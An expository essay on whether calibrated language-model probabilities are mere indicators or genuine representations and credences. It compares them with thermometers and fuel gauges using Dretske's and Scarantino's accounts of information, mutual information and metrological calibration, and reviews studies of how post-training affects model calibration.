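# Natural Indication and Representation in Calibrated Measuring Devices and Language Models

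## Measuring devices, model probabilities and the possibility of error

A state naturally indicates a condition when it reliably occurs with that condition. Smoke indicates fire, and the height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature of the room. By contrast, a state that represents something has content, which amounts to a claim about how things are and can be right or wrong. A map with a lake in the wrong place represents a lake where there is none. Philosophers have long used thermometers, fuel gauges and tree rings to study this difference, and some now apply it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

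Language models raise the question because they produce probabilities, which researchers often treat as credences, or degrees of belief in a proposition. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who talk this way generally mean it literally. They quote Ye and colleagues, who compare two models with equal accuracy but unequal uncertainty to two students who pick the same exam answer but differ in how sure they are.

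Good calibration does not by itself show that a language model has credences. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. A person with that record would seem to have a good sense of how much they know. But a thermometer can also be well calibrated, and it has no beliefs about the temperature, so good calibration is not enough for belief.

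This conclusion leaves open that models have credences and that some other evidence could show it. The technical literature contains a similar concession. As Keeling and Street note, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) grants that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. An engineer who wants a warning signal next to doubtful answers needs only a number that fits the frequencies, whatever produces it. But the possibility of imitation matters to anyone who wants a model to be honest about its own confidence, because the model must then have some confidence to report.

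### Spots, bus bells and stuck gauges

The usual starting point is *Meaning*, a short paper by the philosopher H. P. Grice (1957) that compares two uses of the verb "mean". Someone may say that a patient's spots mean measles, or that three rings of a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. It makes no sense to say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have measles. However, someone can sensibly say that the three rings mean the bus is full, but that the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the bell non-natural, and only natural meaning entails that what is meant is true.

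Grice also noted that the meaning of the three rings can be given as a quoted sentence, "the bus is full", but the meaning of the spots cannot be given as "he has measles". The conductor also meant, or at least should have meant, something by the rings, while nobody meant anything by the spots.

If the spots turn out to come from an allergy, then on Grice's account they never meant measles, and the doctor who thought they did was wrong. Any error about natural meaning is the interpreter's, whereas the bus bell's signal can itself be wrong, even if no passenger hears it.

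Grice then explained non-natural meaning by a speaker's intentions. Roughly, to mean something by an utterance is to intend to produce a belief in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. This is little help with thermometers or brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that Grice took the content of intentions for granted, whereas later theorists wanted to know how any physical state comes to have content. They kept his mark of non-natural meaning, the possibility of falsehood, but looked for another basis for it.

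Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, made one of the best-known attempts. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains Dretske's terms. One state indicates another if it occurs only when the other does, and this is no accident. Smoke indicates fire, for example, if there would have been no smoke without the fire. A state therefore can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold. A state represents a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition. Stich's example is the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms. Any such strip indicates temperature, but the one in the thermostat also has the function of doing so, because a designer put it there for that purpose. Misrepresentation is possible because a thing can fail to perform its function. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, had already tied information to truth with a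 stricter, probabilistic definition, and said that false information is not a kind of information.

A measuring device can represent a state without indicating it. When a fuel gauge's needle sticks at half while the tank empties, the needle no longer indicates a half-full tank, because its position no longer depends on the fuel. But the car's makers designed it to show the fuel level, so it still represents the tank as half full and misrepresents how much fuel is left.

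In metrology, the science of measurement, "indication" means the value that an instrument provides, such as a pointer's position or a displayed number. This is entry 4.1, *indication*, in the field's standard vocabulary, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The everyday word for that value is "reading". A reading of 21.5 °C can be wrong, unlike an indication in the philosophers' strict sense. JCGM's entry 3.3, *indicating measuring instrument*, gives the thermometer as an example and requires only that the instrument's output carry information about the quantity.

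### How a model turns text into probabilities

A language model is a function from a text to a probability distribution. It takes the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely that token is to come next. These numbers sum to 1.

Keeling and Street describe the steps in between. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that tokens with similar uses get similar vectors. A stack of processing blocks, the transformer, then revises each vector in the light of the rest of the text. A final layer produces one score per token, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

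$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive and keeps the order of the logits, and the division makes the values sum to 1.

Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", and that the network gives them logits of 3, 2 and 0.

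| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mat | 3 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| chair | 2 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| train | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between token probabilities and a high one reduces them, without changing the logits. Training usually uses T = 1, but the user can choose any value afterwards.

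To write text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After the question "Who directed Fight Club?" it might pick "David" and then "Fincher". If "David" had a probability of 0.8, and "Fincher" after "David" had 0.95, the probability of the whole answer was 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Many programs also exclude less probable tokens before picking. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

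Even at this level, it is easy to use psychological language. Keeling and Street are sceptical about current ways of measuring credences, yet they describe logits as showing how confident the model is that a token comes next. Nothing in the formula justifies the word "confident" or rules it out.

Training sets the network's weights, which determine the logits. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token at each point in an enormous body of text. A loss function penalises it more the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. This procedure does not check whether the text is true, so a sentence that names the wrong director trains the network in the same way as one that names the right director.

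Post-training follows pretraining and has different aims. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) divide it into two steps. The first trains the model further on example prompts and responses, which teaches it the format and norms of conversation. The second, alignment, uses human rankings of responses to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. These rankings favour true answers indirectly, because raters prefer accurate answers when they can recognise them.

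### Two kinds of calibration

The thermometer argument has a flaw as it stands, because "calibrated" does not mean the same thing for a thermometer as for a model.

Instrument calibration, as JCGM defines it, is a two-step procedure. The first step relates the values that measurement standards provide to the instrument's readings, with the uncertainties on both sides. The second uses that relation to get a measurement result from a reading. Suppose a thermometer reads 1.0, 50.5 and 100.0 in baths that a reference instrument measures at 0, 50 and 100 °C. Ignoring uncertainties, these readings fit the rule that the reading equals 1 plus 0.99 times the temperature, so a later reading of 20.8 gives a result of 20.0 °C. The thermometer still displays 20.8. Changing what it displays would be adjustment, which metrologists distinguish from calibration.

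Probability calibration is a match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Among the answers to which a model gives probability p, a proportion p should be correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{the model gives } p) = p$$

Suppose a model answers 300 questions, assigning a probability of 70% to 200 of its answers and 90% to the other 100. If 140 of the 200 and 90 of the 100 are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated on this set. If only 110 of the 200 are correct, a rate of 55%, it is overconfident at the 70% level.

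A single reading can show that a thermometer is inaccurate, as when it reads 20.8 in a bath at 25 °C, but no single answer can show that a model is badly calibrated in this sense, since three in ten of its 70% answers should be wrong. Unlike an instrument, a model can also be perfectly calibrated without being informative. If half the statements on a test are true, a program that prints "50%" after every statement is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help anyone tell which statements are true. A thermometer stuck at 20 would fail the technician's procedure, because no rule could recover the temperature from its reading.

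So the argument needs a device that displays probabilities, and it still works with one. A barometer maker could keep records for ten years, find that rain followed within a day on 70% of the days when the needle stood in a certain band, and paint "70%" on that band. In a stable climate the dial would be well calibrated in the probability sense, but nobody would say the barometer had a degree of belief in rain.

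A defender of model credences could reply that the maker worked out the barometer's figures, whereas a model's probabilities come from its own training. This reply has some force, but it does not apply to every calibrated model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that engineers can impose calibration from outside, for instance by temperature scaling. They take questions with known answers and choose the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the observed frequencies. This is very much like calibrating and adjusting an instrument. Temperature scaling leaves the weights unchanged, so if the model's beliefs lie in its weights, calibrating it this way gives it no new beliefs.

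### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The phrase "the model's probability" is ambiguous because researchers usually get a confidence figure from a model in one of three ways. Keeling and Street illustrate all three with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. If the model outputs "75%", the researcher records a confidence of 0.75. This figure is generated text, and it is separate from the probability with which the model produced it. The token "75" may have been sampled with a probability of 0.2. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* concludes that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. That seems too strong as a general claim, because engineers also fine-tune models to attach calibrated estimates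 to their assertions, and a model trained this way has learned something about how often its answers are right.

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. If it answers "David Fincher" in 95 trials out of 100, they infer a confidence of about 95%. If it answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer about 40% for Fincher. The estimate depends on the sampling settings as well as the network. In the cat example, sampling from the full distribution at T = 1 gives "mat" in about 70 trials out of 100, while top-k sampling with k = 1 gives it in all 100.

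Counting sampled answers has nonetheless produced striking evidence of calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues used a sampling-based measure that groups answers by meaning. They found that base models, which have had only pretraining, are well calibrated across open-ended question-answering tasks. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, systematically disrupted this calibration, and so did letting the model reason step by step before answering. Nobody imposed the base models' calibration from outside, so they are a harder case for the barometer comparison than models with temperature scaling.

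The remaining method does not use a lottery. The researcher gives the model the statement that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, followed by "True or False?", and takes the output-layer probability of the token "True", say 0.75, as the model's confidence. *Are language models rational?* (2024) objects that a model's probabilities are about the next token rather than whole propositions, as credences are, and this objection applies most directly to this method.

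All three figures are readings, and each needs to be examined separately because the way a model works does not guarantee that they agree. For example, a model could print "99%", answer "Fincher" in 80 trials out of 100, and give "True" a probability of 0.6.

### Three verdicts on one reading

The claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye is popular but false. Suppose that a model gives "True" a probability of 0.8 after this claim, and that "True" would follow it about 80% of the time in the kind of text the model learned from.

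On one view, the 0.8 is only an indicator. It reliably correlates with something, perhaps how often people repeat the claim, but it can't be wrong about anything. If a user reads it as an 80% chance that the claim is true, the mistake is the user's, just as the mistake about the spots was the doctor's.

On another view, the 0.8 represents "True" as having an 80% chance of coming next in the text. This is correct in the example, but it would have been wrong if writers of such text had mostly written "False".

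Alternatively, the 0.8 may represent the world, in which case its content is about the Wall and the Moon. That content is very inaccurate because it gives most of the probability to the wrong answer, but it is not simply false, as the sentence "the Wall is visible" is.

So the same number, with the same causal history, can be accurate, badly inaccurate or incapable of error, depending on what it represents, if anything. A high calibration score would not settle which, and the training objective alone does not settle it either. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens just because pretraining rewarded it for doing so. But they also think that next-token prediction on its own seems ill-suited to giving internal states a function that concerns the world.

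Printed confidence needs separate treatment because the sentence "I am 80% sure that the Wall is visible" has a meaning in English whatever produced it, just as "%" means per cent because people have agreed that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such meaning derived, and the figures on a thermometer's scale have it too. Derived meaning allows the printed sentence to be false, but it does not establish whether any state inside the model represents the Wall or the model's own confidence.

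Choosing among the verdicts requires several tests. Their order matters because most are hard to apply without the results of the earlier ones.

1. What does the state carry information about? A number that varies with neither the text nor the facts is no candidate for representing either.
2. Does the state have a function, a job that it can fail to do?
3. What does that function concern: the next token, or the fact that the sentence is about?
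4. Does the rest of the system use the state, so that changing it would change the output in a fitting way?
5. Can the state itself be in error, as opposed to the person who reads it?
6. Is it a credence? A map represents a coastline and can get it wrong, and a map believes nothing.

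## Working out what a reading carries information about

The position of a fuel gauge's needle depends on how much fuel is in the tank. It also depends on the height of the float that rides on the fuel, and on the current in the wire between the float and the dashboard. So one reading carries information about several conditions, and determining which ones requires a definition.

Dretske gave the best-known definition in 1981. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

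$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if its reading makes this certain. The second condition excludes cases where there was nothing to learn, so the gauge on a tank that is always full never carries the information that the tank is full.

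Dretske explains k with a chess example. Suppose an opponent's knight could have moved to only two squares, because the opponent's other pieces occupy the rest. A signal that the knight is not on one of the two then carries the information that it is on the other, but only for someone who knows that the other squares are occupied.

The probabilities must also reflect a lawful dependence, not a coincidence. If two rooms are both at 72 °F, a thermometer in one carries the information that its own room is at 72 °F, but not that the other room is, because its reading would have been the same if the other room had been freezing.

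On this definition, information cannot be false, because a reading that makes it certain that the tank is half full occurs only when the tank is half full. A needle stuck at half does not make this certain, so it does not carry that information.

Requiring certainty is demanding, but a lower threshold has odd results. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that the tank is full and 0.91 probable that the oil is hot would carry both pieces of information. Yet it might not carry the information that the tank is full and the oil is hot, since the probability of both could be about 0.83. Similarly, a light could carry information about a switch, and the switch about the oil, without the light carrying that information about the oil. A lower threshold also conflicts with Dretske's view that information must be capable of giving knowledge. Someone who draws a ball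 unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

### What has to stay fixed

Hardly any signal meets Dretske's standard if every conceivable fault counts. A spring could weaken, a wire could corrode, or someone could tamper with the needle. Dretske replies that anyone who measures information must treat some conditions as fixed, which he calls the channel conditions, just as people ignore air molecules when they call a refrigerator empty. He admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. Similarly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, twelve tree rings mean twelve years of growth only if the weather was normal, because a tree may not add a ring in a very bad year.

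Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, draws the stronger conclusion that signals carry information only relative to an idealisation that someone has chosen. In one of Chater's examples, a footprint in a flowerbed may carry the information that a murderer escaped through the window if the gardener has spent the last two weeks on the rhododendrons, but not if the gardener could have left it.

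This relativity makes the definition hard to apply to faulty gauges. If an engineer counts a stuck needle as a real possibility, the reading "half" does not carry the information that the tank is half full, even on days when the needle moves freely. If the engineer rules out sticking, the definition does not apply to a needle that does stick.

For a language model, the fixed conditions would include its weights, the wording of the prompt and the kind of question. Even under fixed conditions, a perfectly calibrated probability of 80% for "True" carries at most the information that the statement is probably true. It doesn't carry the information that the statement is true, because one in five statements given that probability is false.

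Mathematical questions cause a separate difficulty. The probability that 7 × 8 = 56 is 1 whatever any signal shows, so by Dretske's second condition no signal carries the information that 7 × 8 = 56. A researcher can avoid this by asking about a test item instead, such as whether the statement on line 12 of a test is true. The answer is uncertain until one knows which statement is there.

### Information as a change in probability

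Animals and people mostly rely on signals that make nothing certain. A vervet monkey's eagle alarm call makes an eagle more likely, and a frown makes anger more likely, but neither guarantees it. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, therefore finds Dretske's conditions too stringent for the sciences of mind. On Scarantino's account, a signal carries information about a condition if it changes that condition's probability, relative to some background data:

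$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, d) \neq P(s \text{ is } F \mid d)$$

The background data d are a set of propositions that need not be known to anyone. Once they are fixed, the signal's effect on the probabilities is objective.

On this account, a reading can carry information about something that is not so. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, give the example of a doorbell that children ring before running away. The ring still carries information about a visitor's being at the door, because a visitor is more likely to be there when the bell rings. But it carries only the information that a visitor is probably there, not that one is there.

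The two sides are closer than the title *Information Without Truth* suggests. Scarantino and Piccinini agree with Dretske that a signal can't carry the information that a visitor is there unless one is, and they point out that he accepted that information about something comes in degrees. More importantly, even on the weaker account, the signal isn't wrong. The ring carried only the information that visitors are likely when the bell rings, and this remains true after the children have run away.

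The weaker account brings back the problem with combining two pieces of information. Suppose two tanks are both full with probability 0.3, only the left is full with probability 0.1, only the right is full with probability 0.1, and otherwise both are empty. Each tank then has a 0.4 chance of being full. A light that comes on when exactly one tank is full raises that chance to 0.5 for each, but lowers the chance that both are full to zero. So it carries information in favour of each tank's being full and against both being full. This is harmless if "information" just means a change in probability, but it means the receiver can't treat each such change as a small assertion to be added to the others.

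Scarantino also separates how far a signal changes a probability from how high the probability is afterwards. A positive screening test may raise the probability of a rare disease from 0.1% to 5%. This is a large change in favour of the disease, which nevertheless remains unlikely. A standard measure of the change is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s_i \mid r_j)}{P(s_i)}$$

where $s_i$ is a possible state and $r_j$ is the signal. It is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. Metrologists arrived at the same quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Ludwik Finkelstein used it in 1975 for the information that an instrument's reading conveys about the state of an object.

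Some philosophers, including Isaac (2018), hold that a list of these numbers, one for each possible state, represents a signal's whole content. If a signal changes the probabilities of four equally likely states to 0.07, 0.80, 0.07 and 0.06, its list is about −1.84, 1.68, −1.84 and −2.06. Scarantino criticizes a similar proposal by Brian Skyrms, arguing that the numbers alone leave out which states they concern and how probable each state has become, both of which a receiver needs to decide what to do.

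### Three fuel gauges

Averaging the same quantity over all combinations of states and signals gives the mutual information:

$$I(S;R) = \sum_{i,j} P(s_i, r_j) \log_2 \frac{P(s_i \mid r_j)}{P(s_i)} = H(S) - H(S \mid R)$$

The entropy H(S) measures the uncertainty about the state before the signal arrives. H(S | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

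Suppose a tank is full, half full or empty with equal probability. The uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. An accurate gauge removes all of this uncertainty, so its reading carries 1.585 bits of information about the tank's level.

Now suppose a factory printed the labels in the wrong places. The gauge shows "half" when the tank is full, "empty" when it is half full, and "full" when it is empty. Every reading is wrong, but each still goes with exactly one fuel level, so no uncertainty remains, and this gauge also carries 1.585 bits.

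A noisy gauge is right 80% of the time and shows each of the two wrong levels 10% of the time. After any reading, the three levels have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. That leaves 0.922 bits of uncertainty:

$$I = 1.585 - (0.8 \times 0.322 + 0.1 \times 3.322 + 0.1 \times 3.322) \approx 0.66$$

Two further cases, the noisy gauge with its labels also rotated and a gauge stuck at "half", show how much a gauge's accuracy can differ from the amount of information it carries.

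| Gauge | How often the reading is right | Information about the fuel level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 100% | 1.585 bits |
| Rotated labels | 0% | 1.585 bits |
| Noisy | 80% | 0.66 bits |
| Noisy, with rotated labels | 10% | 0.66 bits |
| Stuck at "half" | 33% | 0 bits |

The stuck gauge is right a third of the time, but its reading carries no information about the fuel level. The gauge with rotated labels is always wrong, yet a mechanic who knows how the labels were rotated can work out the fuel level from it every time. A driver who trusts those labels will misjudge the level and could set off with an empty tank.

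Rotating the labels, like any one-to-one relabelling, doesn't change the amount of information, because the formula contains only probabilities. It has no term for whether the reading "full" goes with a full tank. Gökel (2018) explains in *The Trouble of Misrepresentation in Dretske's Information-Theoretic Account* that the mathematical theory of communication deals with how much information a signal carries and can't specify what that information is.

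Specifying what information a reading carries does not reveal an error either. By Dretske's definition, the rotated gauge's reading of "half" carries the information that the tank is full, which is true. The noisy gauge is right four times out of five, but its readings never carry the information that the tank is at any particular level. So by this strict definition, a gauge that is always wrong does better than one that is usually right, and neither carries false information.

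Mutual information is also symmetric, so the fuel level carries exactly as much information about the gauge as the gauge carries about the fuel level. Chater describes someone who shouts "Hurrah!" whenever a coin lands heads and "Oh no!" whenever it lands tails. An observer can work out how the coin landed from the shout, or what the shout was from the coin. But nobody would say that a full tank represents the needle as pointing to "full". Representation runs in one direction, so it can't be mutual information alone.

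### From a reading to a measurement result

Metrologists, who have long worked with instruments whose raw readings are unreliable, distinguish a reading from a measurement result. A reading is a state of the instrument, while a measurement result is a claim about the object, such as that its mass is 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68%. JCGM's vocabulary defines a measurement result (entry 2.9) as the set of values that someone attributes to the measured quantity, along with other relevant information, and notes that the result may take the form of a probability distribution. The vocabulary's previous edition also allowed the term to refer to an uncorrected reading.

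Calibration connects the two by establishing a relation between them, which is the subject of the philosopher Eran Tal's *Calibration* (2017). An engineer can write this relation as a calibration function, which takes a reading and returns a result. For some instruments the function only adds an offset or multiplies by a correction factor, according to *indicationValue*, a database entry from PTB, the German metrology institute. The rotated gauge's readings are always wrong, but its calibration function corrects all of them with a list of three entries, in which "half" gives full, "empty" gives half full and "full" gives empty.

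The function for the noisy gauge returns probabilities, so "full" gives an 80% chance of a full tank and a 10% chance of each of the other two levels. For the stuck gauge, "half" gives a one-third chance of each level, the same as before anyone looked at the gauge.

The reading and the result need not be quantities of the same kind, as JCGM notes. Suppose that the mechanic scrapes the labels off the accurate gauge and the rotated one and reads only the angle of the needle. The two instruments are now alike, because all the error in the rotated gauge was in its printed labels. An angle of 40 degrees isn't a fuel level, so it can't be a wrong one, but a calibration function can still convert it into a fuel level.

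A result also depends on assumptions that the instrument does not supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia emphasises that the same readings can support different results under different models of the measurement process. For example, someone who measures a length with a metal rod has to correct for the rod's expansion in warm weather, using a theory of thermal expansion.

What a reading indicates also depends on how often the tank is at each level. The earlier figures for the noisy gauge are correct only if the three levels are equally likely. Suppose instead that the gauge is in a taxi whose tank is full 80% of the time, half full 10% of the time and empty 10% of the time. When the gauge reads "half", the tank now has a 47% chance of being full, a 47% chance of being half full and a 6% chance of being empty. With equally likely levels, the chance of half full was 80%. Similarly, an engineer who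 calibrates a language model on one set of questions can't assume that the correction fits a set with a different share of true statements.

### Rescaling a forecast

A forecasting program can have the same fault as the rotated gauge. Suppose it gives a 90% chance of rain on 100 days, and rain falls on 70 of them. On another 100 days it gives a 20% chance, and rain falls on 30. The forecasts are too extreme, but an engineer can correct them by replacing every 90% with 70% and every 20% with 30%. The table compares this correction with two other replacements.

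| Version | Figure on the wetter 100 days | Figure on the drier 100 days | Calibrated? | Information about rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90% | 20% | No | 0.119 bits |
| Rescaled | 70% | 30% | Yes | 0.119 bits |
| Swapped | 30% | 70% | No | 0.119 bits |
| Merged | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0 bits |

Rain fell on half of the 200 days, so the initial uncertainty about rain was 1 bit. Knowing which group a day belongs to reduces this to 0.881 bits. The original, rescaled and swapped figures all identify the group, so each set carries 0.119 bits. Rescaling makes the program perfectly calibrated but adds nothing to what a well-informed user could have learned from it. Merging the figures also gives perfect calibration, but it destroys the information because it is not one-to-one.

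So a change in calibration alone is no evidence that a system has gained or lost information about the world. For example, engineers use temperature scaling to calibrate language models. If the only possible answers are "True" and "False", a temperature of 2 turns a probability of 90% into 75%, since odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. Each original probability produces a different new one, so anyone who knows the temperature can recover the original.

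When there are more than two answers, however, temperature scaling can change how much information the top probability carries on its own. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two answers on one question, and 50% to one answer and 25% to each of two others on another. A temperature of 2 leaves the top probability at 50% on the first question but lowers it to 41% on the second, so two readings that were the same now differ. The full set of probabilities still carries the same amount of information, because the original set can be recovered from it.

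### Whose standard makes the unscaled figure wrong?

The forecaster's "90%" was wrong because people use "90%" for things that happen nine times out of ten. If the program had displayed "A" on the wetter days and "B" on the drier ones, the engineer would have had nothing to correct and would only have learned that it rained on 70% of A days and 30% of B days. A language model's token probabilities aren't labeled as probabilities of anything beyond the next token. An engineer who calls one of them overconfident about the facts has compared it with an answer key.

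Early makers of thermometers had a harder task, because they had no independently known temperatures to check their instruments against. Thermometers containing different fluids differed in which temperature intervals they showed as equal, and nobody could use a theory of temperature to choose between the fluids without already having a way to measure temperature. According to the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, the makers relied on rough judgements of hot and cold to develop crude instruments, then used those instruments to correct the judgements and develop better instruments. Even now, metrologists usually have to judge accuracy by comparing imperfect measurements with one another, and those measurements could share a bias.

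An engineer who tests a language model can usually look up whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The difficulty is that the engineer could reasonably compare the model's figures with either the facts or the text it learned from, as in the Great Wall example. Suppose "True" follows a group of statements 90% of the time in that text, but only 70% of the statements are true. A figure of 90% from the model would then match the text but be 20 percentage points too high for the facts. The engineer could write a calibration function to match either one, and the model's figures would carry the same information about the truth in both cases.

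A statistical model can fit the answers to a questionnaire well without establishing what the questionnaire measures, so psychologists also check whether different procedures for measuring the same attribute agree. Researchers could similarly compare a language model's printed confidence, its sampled answers and its probability for "True". Agreement would be some evidence of a common source, but that source could be how often people repeat a claim.

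Asking what causes a reading is also not enough to establish what it carries information about. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. By that criterion, a fuel gauge is a valid measure of both the fuel and the float's height, since the fuel moves the float and the float moves the needle. A language model's figure can result from a similar chain of causes, in which the facts influence what people write and the writing influences the model's weights.

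If a fuel gauge's float leaks and sinks in a full tank, the needle drops to "empty", which is correct about the float's height but wrong about the fuel level. People call this a faulty reading because the gauge's function is to show the fuel level. Unless a model's 90% also has a function of this kind, there is as little reason to call it a mistake about the facts as a correct report about the text.

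## Testing what language model probabilities track

After the words "I tossed a coin and it landed", a model's probability for "heads" could track how often writers continue such a sentence that way, the 50% chance that a tossed coin lands heads, or whether this particular coin landed heads. Text frequency, chance and truth are usually related, because what people write depends partly on what tends to happen and on what is true. A probability that carries information about one of them therefore tends to carry information about the others, so researchers need unusual test items to tell which one it tracks.

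| Quantities | Items that separate them | Telling result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text frequency and truth | Popular false claims | A high probability for the false answer follows the text |
| Text frequency and chance | Dice and coins, if writers favour some outcomes | A probability of 1/6 for each side of a die follows the chance |
| Chance and truth | A coin toss whose result the prompt reports | A probability near 100% for the reported result follows the truth |

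Text frequency and truth also diverge for true sentences that people rarely write. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "A computer is not an airplane". After "A computer is not an", the very small model SmolLM2-135M gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, because the probability is divided among all the things a computer is not. That was still about 170 times the probability it gave "airplane" after "A computer is an". The figure therefore carried information about which sentence was true, but it can't be read as the probability that the sentence was true.

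### Multiple-choice tests before 2025

Exam questions with lettered options avoid this problem, because the options are few and each has a one-token label. Researchers usually summarise the results in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by the probability that the model gave them, find the gap between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

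$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. The overconfident model in the earlier example got 110 of 200 answers right at 70% confidence and 90 of 100 at 90%, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0. The first bin holds two thirds of the answers, so the error is two thirds of 0.15, or 0.10.

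*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models were not well calibrated on question answering, even where they were accurate. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues got much better results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the answer options (A), (B) and so on, and compared the probabilities of the labels. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size, and again when the prompt included a few solved examples.

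Calibration depended heavily on the question's format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", even the largest model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell. Ordinary multiple choice only requires a model to compare a few concrete answers, whereas "none of the above" requires it to reject each of them separately. The same model was well calibrated, except near 0% and 100%, when the prompt proposed a single answer and offered "True" and "False" as the options. But when the model had generated the proposed answer itself and the prompt had no solved examples, its probability for "True" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

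Kadavath and colleagues also found good calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a misconception. This is the most relevant result for separating text from truth, because it seems to show that the probabilities track the facts rather than what people commonly write. But the exam format could also explain the result. In text that looks like an exam with an answer key, the letter after "Answer:" is usually the correct one, so a model that tracked only how such text continues would also track the truth, even on questions where misconceptions are common.

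In 2023 tests on part of MMLU, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining, meaning that its probabilities for the answer options generally matched how often those options were correct. They matched much less well after post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time.

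Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration worsened when they used human feedback to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it on three tests. Since changing the temperature can't add knowledge, this suggests that post-training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme and had left much of the information in place.

### What post-training changes

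More recent models show the same loss. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on MMLU. To find out whether the training or the chat format caused the loss, they tested each post-trained model both with a plain prompt and with the usual markers for the user's and assistant's turns. The table gives the calibration errors.

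| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Training accounts for most of the damage, and the chat format adds a little. Meanwhile accuracy rose, by an average of 3.7 percentage points from post-training and another 1.1 from the chat format. So the models got better at the questions while their probabilities got worse as a guide to which answers were right. (These errors cover the probabilities of all four options, not just the one the model chose, so they aren't directly comparable with errors from studies that score only the top answer.)

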